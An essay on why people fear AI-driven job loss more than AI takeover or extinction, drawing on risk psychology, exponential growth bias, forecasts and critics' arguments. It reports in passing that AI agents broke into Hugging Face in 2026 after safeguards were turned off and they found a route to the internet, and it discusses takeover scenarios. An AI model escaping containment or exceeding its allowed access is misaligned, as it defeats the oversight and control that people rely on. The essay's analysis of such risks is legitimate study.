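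Another reply is that people don't picture AI as uncontrollable. Weber made a similar point about climate change, which seems manageable if you imagine it as a slow rise in temperature that you could escape by moving from Miami to Vancouver. People may imagine AI as an app they can close. Using it every day makes it familiar, and familiarity makes hazards seem less risky. People also tend to see useful technologies as safer, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applied the same research tradition to AI. This reply is plausible, but it changes the explanation. People would fear a takeover less because they don't believe AI could escape human control, not because they can't picture it.

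People may also dread mass unemployment for the reasons Slovic identified. An illustrator can look for new clients, but she can't do much about AI replacing workers across the whole economy, which has never happened and could be catastrophic. This would explain why people worry more about jobs in general than about their own, which the self-reference effect can't explain.

YouGov's list of possible effects of AI gives some support to both views. Deepfakes, which many people have seen, most often caused strong concern, as we would expect if salience matters. But more people were at least somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight than about jobs, which fits the view that people dread losing control. Far fewer were concerned about extinction than about either of these. Dread can't explain this unless many people consider extinction too unlikely to worry about.

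### What films have made easy to picture

People can also picture an AI catastrophe, because they have seen one in films. A robot uprising may well be easier to picture than a publisher quietly cancelling a commission. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey it cites, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most participants described films such as *The Matrix* when asked for their impressions of AI.

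Trippenbach and colleagues reply that films make the danger seem like fantasy, with heroes and killer robots, so people don't take it seriously. But fiction can still frighten people about real dangers. Tversky and Kahneman thought many of their readers must have felt that nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film in which one started by accident, though they didn't test this. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion. They argue that it worked because people already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War.

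The reply about fantasy is convincing if fear depends on a plausible story and not just a memorable picture. *The Terminator* shows machines hunting people, but it doesn't explain how today's chatbots could lead to that, which a good talk might do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and conversation at Harvard about existential risk from advanced AI. The median estimate of that risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and estimates rose most among people who had known least about the subject. An audience with a median estimate of 50% beforehand is hardly typical, and the estimates may have fallen again within a week. But these people became more worried without experiencing any harm from AI.

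The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 gave people a real example to remember, but by September only liberals were more worried about extinction than in 2023. This suggests that a memorable example is not enough to raise worry across the public. Conservatives may have remembered the break-in too, but concluded that OpenAI had been careless, which is a much less frightening story than AI escaping human control.

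## The view that people misjudge rapid growth and avoid thinking about death

People can see what AI can do now from a memorable incident like the break-in. The larger risks depend on what it will be able to do in a few years, which people have to work out for themselves. A programmer whose tools write half her code may never ask what those tools will be doing in 2029. Trippenbach and colleagues think two biases make people less likely to recognize these risks. People underestimate exponential growth, so they don't see how soon AI could become dangerous, and they avoid anything that reminds them of death.

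### How people extend a curve

Suppose AI can complete programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every six months. After six months, AI can do one-hour tasks. Someone who extends that first step in a straight line will expect the length to grow by another half an hour every six months.

| Time from now | Doubling every six months | Straight line |
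|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| One year | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Two years | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Three years | 32 hours | 3.5 hours |

After three years the true figure has grown 64-fold, to most of a working week, while the straight-line forecast has grown only sevenfold, to a morning. But the two differ by only half an hour after the first year, so the programmer would have little reason to notice her mistake until it was large.

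This mistake is an example of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue rising series of numbers and graphs by intuition. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, report that when a quantity in these experiments multiplied by e^b at each step, people continued it roughly as if it multiplied by e^(βb). An accurate person would have a β of 1, but β was typically below 0.2.

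A β of 0.2 produces a worse forecast than drawing a straight line. Someone who has watched a quantity double at every step expects it to grow by only about 15% a step from then on. After six more steps, she expects it to be 2.3 times as large, when it will be 64 times as large.

The title of the 1978 paper indicates that seeing more of the series didn't help people judge its growth, so years of watching chatbots improve may not help either. People do better with quantities that shrink, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977). It might therefore be easier to grasp that the price of an AI-written program halves every few months than that the number of programs you can buy for $100 doubles.

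Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong* that a seminal early study of how people extrapolate exponential growth is seriously flawed, although researchers increasingly cite it. Newer experiments are a safer basis for the claim that people misjudge such growth.

### Educated people make the same mistake

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) tested 227 students, nearly all at Swiss universities, in March 2020, when exponential growth was often in the news. They excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering. The most common subjects among the participants were law, medicine and architecture. The students imagined a country with 974 cases of a disease and guessed, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days. Half saw the growth rate as a daily percentage, and half saw the same rate as a doubling time.

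| Growth | Correct answer | Median guess from the percentage | Median guess from the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |

When growth was fast, 90% of the students who saw a percentage guessed too low, as did 67% of those who saw a doubling time. The median guess was 15,000, much closer to the straight-line answer of about 8,600 than to a million. More than 80% of the students thought most other participants had guessed too low, so knowing about the bias did not protect them from it. In another experiment, reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, people strongly overestimated how accurate their guesses were.

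But among students who saw the slower growth expressed as a doubling time, the median guess was slightly too high. The bias therefore varies, and how badly people misjudge AI should depend on how fast it is improving and how that is described to them. Scattered data also make the bias worse. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people, who extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were scattered. Scores on AI tests are scattered too, because each new model improves more on some tests than on others.

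### Correcting the bias during the pandemic

The best evidence that this bias affects people's views on policy comes from the coronavirus pandemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020. In one, people guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46%. Someone who misjudges AI in the same way might remember the chatbots of 2023 as better than they were and see today's as only a small improvement.

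In the next study, half of the participants first read a three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Their guesses were more accurate than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more. In the last study, everyone learned the doubling time and predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead. Some people first made four intermediate guesses, one for every three days. Their final predictions were nearly three times as high as other people's, and they also supported distancing more. Chance alone would produce a difference in support this large about one time in 50 for the first of these studies and one time in 40 for the second. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also reduced the bias and increased support for distancing.

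This would be easy to try with AI, but it might not work as well. Everyone knew what a coronavirus case was and agreed that more cases were worse. Nobody has a similar count for AI, and many people who expect AI to improve quickly are looking forward to that.

Lammers and colleagues also found that conservatives underestimated the virus's growth more than liberals did, which they attribute to President Trump's playing it down. This difference probably doesn't explain why liberals now worry more about AI ending humanity. The two groups were about equally worried in 2023, and conservatives are unlikely to have become worse at extrapolation since then. Trump also played down fears about AI, so conservatives may have followed his lead both times.

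People also underestimate how much slowing growth helps. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that this error was even larger than people's mistakes about growth would suggest. If AI doubled every year instead of every six months, it would grow eightfold in three years instead of 64-fold. Someone who assumed straight-line growth would expect fourfold growth instead of sevenfold, and might see little benefit in slowing down. Yet by autumn 2026 most Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, presumably for reasons that didn't depend on estimating its growth correctly.

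### How AI forecasts turned out

People have underestimated AI's recent progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By his scoring, the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

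| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
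| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most on the two tests, so the typical forecasts were even further off.

Exponential growth bias would produce these errors, but so would other mistakes. Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. The first is a clear example of the bias. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Second, AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty and would have worked well if progress had slowed.

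The researchers probably forecast 2054 because they thought a famous open problem needed some kind of insight that AI lacked, so their forecast doesn't look like a misjudgment of rapid growth. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low, but most of the others were fairly close. A one-year forecast is a weak test of the bias, since a straight line and an exponential curve are still close after a year. Even so, these forecasters expected more of AI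 by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026. Such a large difference between two sets of forecasts for the same test is surprising if everyone is bad at extrapolating growth.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that exponential growth bias made *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, feel unrealistic, so people dismissed it. Todd reports that events have so far moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. People who dismissed it because they thought progress couldn't be that fast were mostly wrong about the pace. But the frightening part of the scenario comes later, and the accuracy of its early steps doesn't establish that the later ones will happen.

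### From mathematics to everything else

Correctly predicting how fast AI will improve in one field isn't enough reason to expect superintelligence, because the progress might stay in that field. Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about this. He had been arguing for a year and a half that AI models were less productive because they couldn't learn as people do. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

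Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 it could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, then solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

Patel argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can test by experiment. A system that tries thousands of ideas and borrows from neighbouring fields could help them a great deal without producing a deep theory. Once AI can do AI research as well as the best people, Patel expects it to improve quickly at everything else.

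The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. The reply is fair for AI research if most progress there comes from trying things out. It is less convincing for jobs with no quick way to check whether an idea worked, such as running a school.

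Patel also cites signs that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

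If AI speeds up its own development, even a forecast that correctly extrapolates past exponential growth will be too low. In the earlier example, six doublings of six months each take three years. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, all six take about 22 months. People who find ordinary exponential growth hard to picture will presumably find this even harder.

Mathematicians saw the same results as Patel, and many of the younger ones worried mainly about their careers. They may have underestimated the trend, but they may also have found Patel's argument about AI research weak or never heard it. A novelist who has watched chatbots get better at dialogue is even less likely to have a theory about how that leads to superintelligence.

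### Why misjudging growth might affect one fear more than the other

Exponential growth bias should make people underestimate future job disruption as well as the larger risks. It can explain why they fear job disruption more only if it makes them underestimate the larger risks by more. That could happen if an AI takeover requires much more capable AI than mass job losses do.

Suppose AI would replace most programmers once it was five times as capable as today, and could take over once it was 50 times as capable. These numbers are invented, and capability may not be a single quantity that can be multiplied. If capability doubles every six months, AI reaches the first level in about 14 months and the second in under three years. Someone who assumes that capability grows by a fixed amount, equal to today's level, every six months would expect the first in two years and the second in more than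 24. Their estimate would be about 10 months too late for the job losses and more than 21 years too late for the takeover.

If people misjudge rapid growth, that would support the view that delay makes larger risks feel smaller. A three-year delay can't plausibly make a catastrophe feel smaller than a job loss next year, but a 25-year delay might. People who misjudge growth could be discounting a near risk as if it were decades away.

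People's predictions about timing give mixed support to the view that they misjudge rapid growth. In 2024, Swedes who foresaw mass unemployment or uncontrollable superintelligence generally expected the unemployment sooner, as the example would suggest. But in 2023, Americans who expected superintelligence gave a median guess of five years, much sooner than most experts expected at the time, which suggests they could imagine rapid progress. The public may underestimate AI's scores on tests it has never heard of and still expect superintelligence soon.

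A person can also be right about what AI will be able to do and still not be afraid. Someone could agree with every date in Patel's forecast of AI capabilities and expect AI to cure cancer and do as it is told. Better extrapolation can't settle how well future AI systems would treat people, which Patel describes as one important disagreement in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

Harm from AI does not necessarily grow as fast as its capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated how capable AI would become, but they correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

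Schonger and Sele note that most real growth eventually runs into limits, so an S-shaped curve may be a better model in the long run. Someone who doubts that AI will keep growing exponentially may have exponential growth bias, but the cost of chips and electricity and the failed predictions about earlier technologies are also reasons for doubt.

### Terror management theory

Underestimating growth could explain why some people never think of an AI catastrophe, and avoiding thoughts of death is supposed to explain why others think of one but then stop thinking about it.

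The idea comes from terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, knowing that they will die could terrify people, and they control this fear by believing that they are valuable members of a culture that will outlast them. When something reminds them of death, they defend that culture and their own self-esteem more strongly. An extinction warning is an especially unpleasant reminder because it implies that their culture will not outlast them.

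An illustrator who reads that AI may kill everyone would first push the thought away, perhaps by telling herself that the danger is decades off. Later, when she is no longer thinking about death, she would hold more tightly to what she already believed. The warning could therefore leave her more favourable to AI if she believed that technology makes life better, or more hostile to it if she believed that technology companies are greedy and reckless. So the theory gives a reason to expect warnings to backfire with some people, but not everyone.

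Trippenbach and colleagues expect warnings that AI could kill everyone to backfire with most people. They argue that a message as bold as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book about superintelligence, will catch people's attention and then make them dismiss it. They acknowledge that such warnings persuaded many people who now work on AI safety, but suggest that these people are unusually able to face the thought of death. That may be true, but it makes the claim difficult to test, because anyone a warning persuades can count as an exception.

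### The replication record

Hundreds of experiments seem to support terror management theory. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke, Martens and Faucher covered 277 of them and found a moderate average effect. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so averages of published results tend to be too high.

Many Labs 4, a collaboration between psychology laboratories, tested the theory by repeating a well-known experiment from 1994. In the original, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticized it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic author more strongly. Many Labs 4 found no such effect among about 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories. Some laboratories followed a procedure that the theory's supporters had helped to design, but this did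 not change the result.

Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that the team had departed from its preregistered plan, and that the effect did appear in some of the laboratories when the analysis followed that plan. Other researchers then reanalysed the data in many different ways and found mostly evidence against the effect. One failed replication can't refute a whole theory, but this one counts against one of the theory's central findings and is a reason to be much less confident in predictions based on it about how people will respond to AI warnings.

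The replication tested whether thinking about death makes people defend their country, not whether people avoid thinking about death. Such avoidance seems likely, given that people put off writing wills, and it could be real even if the rest of terror management theory is wrong.

### Whether the thought of death keeps people from worrying about AI

In 2023, Americans were much more likely to tell YouGov that they were concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons than from AI. Avoiding thoughts of death can't explain the difference, because extinction would kill everyone in either case, so people should turn away from both risks. A more likely explanation is that people know nuclear weapons can kill millions and aren't sure that AI can.

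The pandemic poses another difficulty for this view. The coronavirus was killing people when Lammers and colleagues ran their studies, yet participants who grasped how fast it was spreading became more willing to act. They may have coped with the fear because they could protect themselves by staying at home. Staying at home wouldn't protect people from an AI takeover, so helplessness might be a stronger reason than fear of death for not thinking about it.

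Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence doesn't fit mortality avoidance very well either. Existential risk came last of the six themes in their message test, but weapons of mass destruction came third, and the news story that led people to search Google was about a teenager's suicide. People may find one stranger's death easier to face than their own, but that would mean they aren't put off by death in general.

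Little evidence suggests that frightening messages usually backfire, either. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on such messages, mostly about health. They found that the messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. Warnings about AI might be an exception, because most people have no step they can take in response that is equivalent to a smoker quitting. But the Harvard audience was more worried after hearing a talk on AI and extinction, and American concern about extinction recovered between 2024 and 2026 while the warnings continued.

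Trippenbach and colleagues took both biases from general psychology and did not measure either in the people who judged their messages. For exponential growth bias, they could have asked people to extend a curve of AI progress and checked whether those who drew it too flat were less worried about a takeover. Mortality avoidance is harder to measure, because a person who ignores an article about extinction may find it too frightening, too boring or wrong. An opinion poll can't distinguish people who dismiss the risk because they can't bear to think about it from people who have thought about it and don't believe it. One test would be to offer people the same article with and without any mention of death and record how many read each version.

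## The view that fearing job loss more is reasonable

Some people have thought about an AI catastrophe and concluded that it won't happen, or at least not soon. If they are right, fearing job loss more is reasonable and doesn't have to be explained by bias.

### Harms that have already happened

The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) is a well-known early statement of this view, published within weeks of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. It argued that doomsday talk encouraged countries to race for powerful AI, which helped technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. It also argued that such talk let executives and technologists dominate the debate and leave everyone else out.

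Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024) that companies had trained AI on the work of artists and authors without paying them, and that employers were laying people off and then rehiring them at lower pay to correct the software's output. Hanna and Bender called these harms real and AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined".

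Critics returned to the argument in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. The post had over 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10% within a decade. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball pointed instead to "real and present" dangers such as fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright. He complained that nobody had asked Hubinger where the 10% came from. Branko Marcetic made a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026).

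These critics have a point that job loss is easier to estimate from evidence than an AI takeover is. An illustrator can estimate her future losses starting from the covers she has already lost, while any estimate of the chance of a takeover has to rest on arguments about systems that don't exist yet. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that the unknowns multiply the further ahead people forecast, which makes it impractical to plan around distant dangers. These problems make the takeover estimate less reliable, but they don't justify confidence that the risk is low.

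The line between observed and inferred harm is also less clear than the critics suggest. Much of the public's fear about jobs concerns the next 20 years, and economists still can't say how much of the fall in young people's employment AI caused. AI agents, meanwhile, have already broken into Hugging Face. Coxon cited the break-in when CNN asked how extinction might come about, and Ball thought it a feeble answer. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI for turning off safeguards and accidentally leaving the agents a route to the internet. She is probably right, but people could also lose control of a more capable system through carelessness, so her explanation isn't very reassuring.

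Later events have weakened part of the older case for this view. Hanna and Bender wrote that language models couldn't reason, and they doubted OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems that weren't in their training data. A 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, called AI "far from being able to decide on and then plan out" the steps of a destructive scheme. By autumn 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and agents had planned and carried out a break-in, so an inability to plan is no longer a reason to dismiss the risk of catastrophe.

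The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) expects superintelligence eventually, but writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that he has never seen a convincing account of how it would kill every last person, even if that were its goal. This is a good objection to predictions of extinction by 2030, but a weaker one to predictions of a takeover, which people could survive.

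Others reject the idea of AI as a rival. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Someone who agrees with them could expect AI to disrupt many occupations but see no reason to fear that it will seize power.

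### Comparing expected harm

The expected harm of an outcome is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose a worker has a 10% chance of losing her job each year, and call the harm of that loss 1. Her expected harm from job loss is then 0.1 a year. Suppose also that a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad for her, so that she would rather lose her job for certain than accept more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe with a 0.1% chance each year has the same expected harm as the job loss, because 0.001 × 100 is also 0.1.

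It is reasonable for her to fear job loss more if she thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%, but this is hard to defend on expected harm if she thinks the chance is well above that.

| View of the catastrophe | Chance per year | Expected harm per year | Compared with job loss (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm sceptic | 0.01% | 0.01 | One tenth |
| Break-even | 0.1% | 0.1 | Equal |
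| 1% over five years | about 0.2% | 0.2 | Twice |
| Hubinger: 10% over ten years | about 1% | 1 | Ten times |
| Christiano: about 10% over the next year | 10% | 10 | 100 times |

The third row is roughly what Forecasting Research's median expert expected by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. But that estimate was for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which most people might survive. If the worker considers only her own chance of dying, the harm to her might be closer to 10 than to 100, and job loss would again be the greater concern. The median expert's estimate could therefore support fearing either one more. Hubinger's and Christiano's estimates support fearing catastrophe more, unless the worker thinks it would be hardly worse for her than losing her job.

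The break-even point also depends on how likely a person is to lose work. An illustrator with a 50% chance of losing most of her work this year can reasonably fear job loss more unless the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%. For an electrician with a 1% chance of losing his job, the break-even point is only 0.01%. The defence is therefore strongest for people in the occupations AI has hit hardest and weaker for the many who think their own job is safe, unless they are worried on other people's behalf. If they are, they should also count the other people a catastrophe would harm.

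Most voters in The Argument's poll said AI was not likely to cause extinction, but this doesn't show whether they put the chance above or below the threshold. A person could call both a 5% chance and a 0.0001% chance "not likely".

### What a worried person can do

People can do something about their own careers, but hardly anyone can do much to prevent extinction. Forlini describes a friend, an arts reporter, who asked in a group chat what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse". Forlini complains that Coxon's post had no answer. It named no project to shut down and no law to pass, so it was more likely to make people anxious than to change anything.

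Advice about work is much more specific than advice about larger AI risks. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026) call preparing people for the jobs that remain "something we can control". Their example is the University of California, San Francisco, which trains its employees to perform X-rays and other scans in an 18-month course. The university pays the $15,000 cost per trainee, and the median salary for the job in the region is about $142,000.

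Suppose the worker with a 10% chance of losing her job could halve that chance by spending 100 hours on a course. That would reduce her expected harm by 0.05. If she spent the same 100 hours campaigning for AI safety, she might lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in a billion, which would reduce her expected harm by 0.0000001. The course is the better use of her time even if she agrees with Christiano about the odds.

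But a catastrophe would harm everyone. If it were as bad for each of the other eight billion people as for her, her 100 hours of campaigning would avoid an expected harm of about 800, far more than the course would. These numbers are invented, and her influence might well be zero, but the example shows that the argument from control is strong only for someone deciding what is best for herself.

The argument from control also concerns what people should do, not what they should fear. Slovic found that people generally dread hazards more when they can't control them, so a lack of control probably isn't why they worry less about extinction. And a worker may have less control over her career than she hopes, especially if retraining means giving up a craft she loves.

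### Failed predictions about work

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

Ten years after Hinton's claim that radiologists were obsolete, the US has about 10% more active radiologists, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. About a fifth of the 7,469 radiology jobs advertised in May 2026 had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images.

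Radiologists kept their jobs partly because reading scans is only one of their tasks. They also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. The law helped too, since the American public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if an AI missed a tumour.

Critics use failed predictions like this one to argue against extinction warnings. If Hinton was so wrong about a profession anyone could observe, they see little reason to trust him about the end of humanity. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) points out that technology leaders said years ago that AI would take people's jobs, and he sees the talk of extinction as more of the same.

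The failed prediction in this argument was about jobs, so it is at least as good a reason to worry less about job loss as to worry less about extinction. By itself, it can't justify fearing job loss more. A critic would also have to argue that job losses have since begun, despite the failed forecast. Some evidence supports this, and O'Donnell and Mike Jones themselves think AI may be removing the routine work that beginners used to learn on, even in occupations that survive.

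The reasons radiologists kept their jobs don't apply to an AI takeover either. Payment rules and liability slow down hospitals that want to replace staff, but they wouldn't stop an AI system that people had lost control of. In *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, Dans (2026) separates Hinton's claims about AI from his claim about radiologists, and reports that nearly all radiologists now use AI every day. Hinton was mainly wrong about what hospitals would do with AI, whereas the fear of a takeover depends more on what AI will be able to do and whether people can control it. In recent years, most forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities.

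### Warnings that may help the companies

AI companies may also profit from frightening people. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls extinction warnings "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. Warning that a machine could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful, which attracts investors. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share listings, and suggests that such warnings also make AI seem capable of routine office work.

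Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe their own warnings. Serazio doesn't accuse the people giving the warnings of lying either, but he thinks a sincere warning can still work as advertising. Marcus likewise argues that a decade of such warnings has mainly made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invested billions more after each one.

AI companies sometimes make their products sound scarier than they are. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), OpenAI published an alarming story about GPT-4's behaviour in the document that accompanied the model's release, but left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model. Readers who later learned about that help would have had good reason to be less frightened.

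In general, though, a motive for giving a warning is a reason to ignore the warning, not to believe the opposite. If a company would announce that its product might end the world whether or not this was true, the announcement should not change a listener's estimate of the risk. The many Americans who distrust AI leaders would therefore still have to use other evidence to decide how likely a catastrophe is.

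The same suspicion applies to claims about jobs. A company that says its software can do the work of half a customer's staff is more obviously making a sales pitch than one that warns its software might kill people. Companies that blame layoffs on AI may also prefer that explanation to admitting that business is bad. The illustrator knows firsthand that she has lost commissions, but people worried about the next 20 years are relying partly on the industry's forecasts.

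Many of the people warning about extinction don't work for AI companies. More than 100 AI professors signed the 2023 statement (Brauner and Chan, 2023, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). Hinton left Google that year to speak more freely, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable" (Ball, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*). Coxon accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly, so he was probably not trying to promote them.

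Independence doesn't make these people right, and Bender, Marcus and Mitchell are independent too. Ball argues that the industry has shaped how everyone talks about AI, so even a professor with no shares in OpenAI may have absorbed its assumptions. That is possible but hard to test, and someone could raise a similar suspicion about the critics. Because there are independent scientists on both sides, the company's motives have little bearing on who is right.

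### A small chance of a very large harm

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to Nature's editors in *Big bang, low bar*. The title is his slogan for a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He accused the editors of overlooking this rule when they dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering".

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. Price suggests that a technology that might kill eight billion people should meet a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which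 has about one serious accident per ten million flights. The comparison is crude, as he admits, partly because nobody knows what would count as one "flight" of AI.

Price also thinks that those who want to set aside a risk of extinction need a much stronger case than their opponents, because wrongly dismissing the risk would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously. Criminal courts similarly put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to make a strong enough case for setting the risk aside.

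An obvious objection is that this rule lets anyone demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him an enormous reward. The mugger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that its expected value seems to justify paying. Price replies that the chances experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply to someone who thinks those experts' estimates are at least worth considering, but it would not persuade Ball, who thinks Hubinger made up his estimate.

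Even if Price is right that the risk deserves attention, he has not shown that ordinary people should fear it. A pilot goes through a safety checklist before every flight without being afraid of crashing. Price puts the responsibility on institutions, including scientific journals, and an illustrator could accept his argument and still worry mostly about her commissions.

Governments would be less justified in sharing the illustrator's priorities because, unlike her, they can regulate AI companies and have to consider everyone's risks. Suppose one worker in ten has a 10% chance of losing their job to AI each year and the rest have none. The average chance is then 1%, and the break-even chance of catastrophe falls from 0.1% to 0.01% a year. It would fall further if governments also counted future generations. So the illustrator could reasonably spend her evenings looking for new clients and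 still vote for a candidate who promised to deal with the risk of an AI takeover first.

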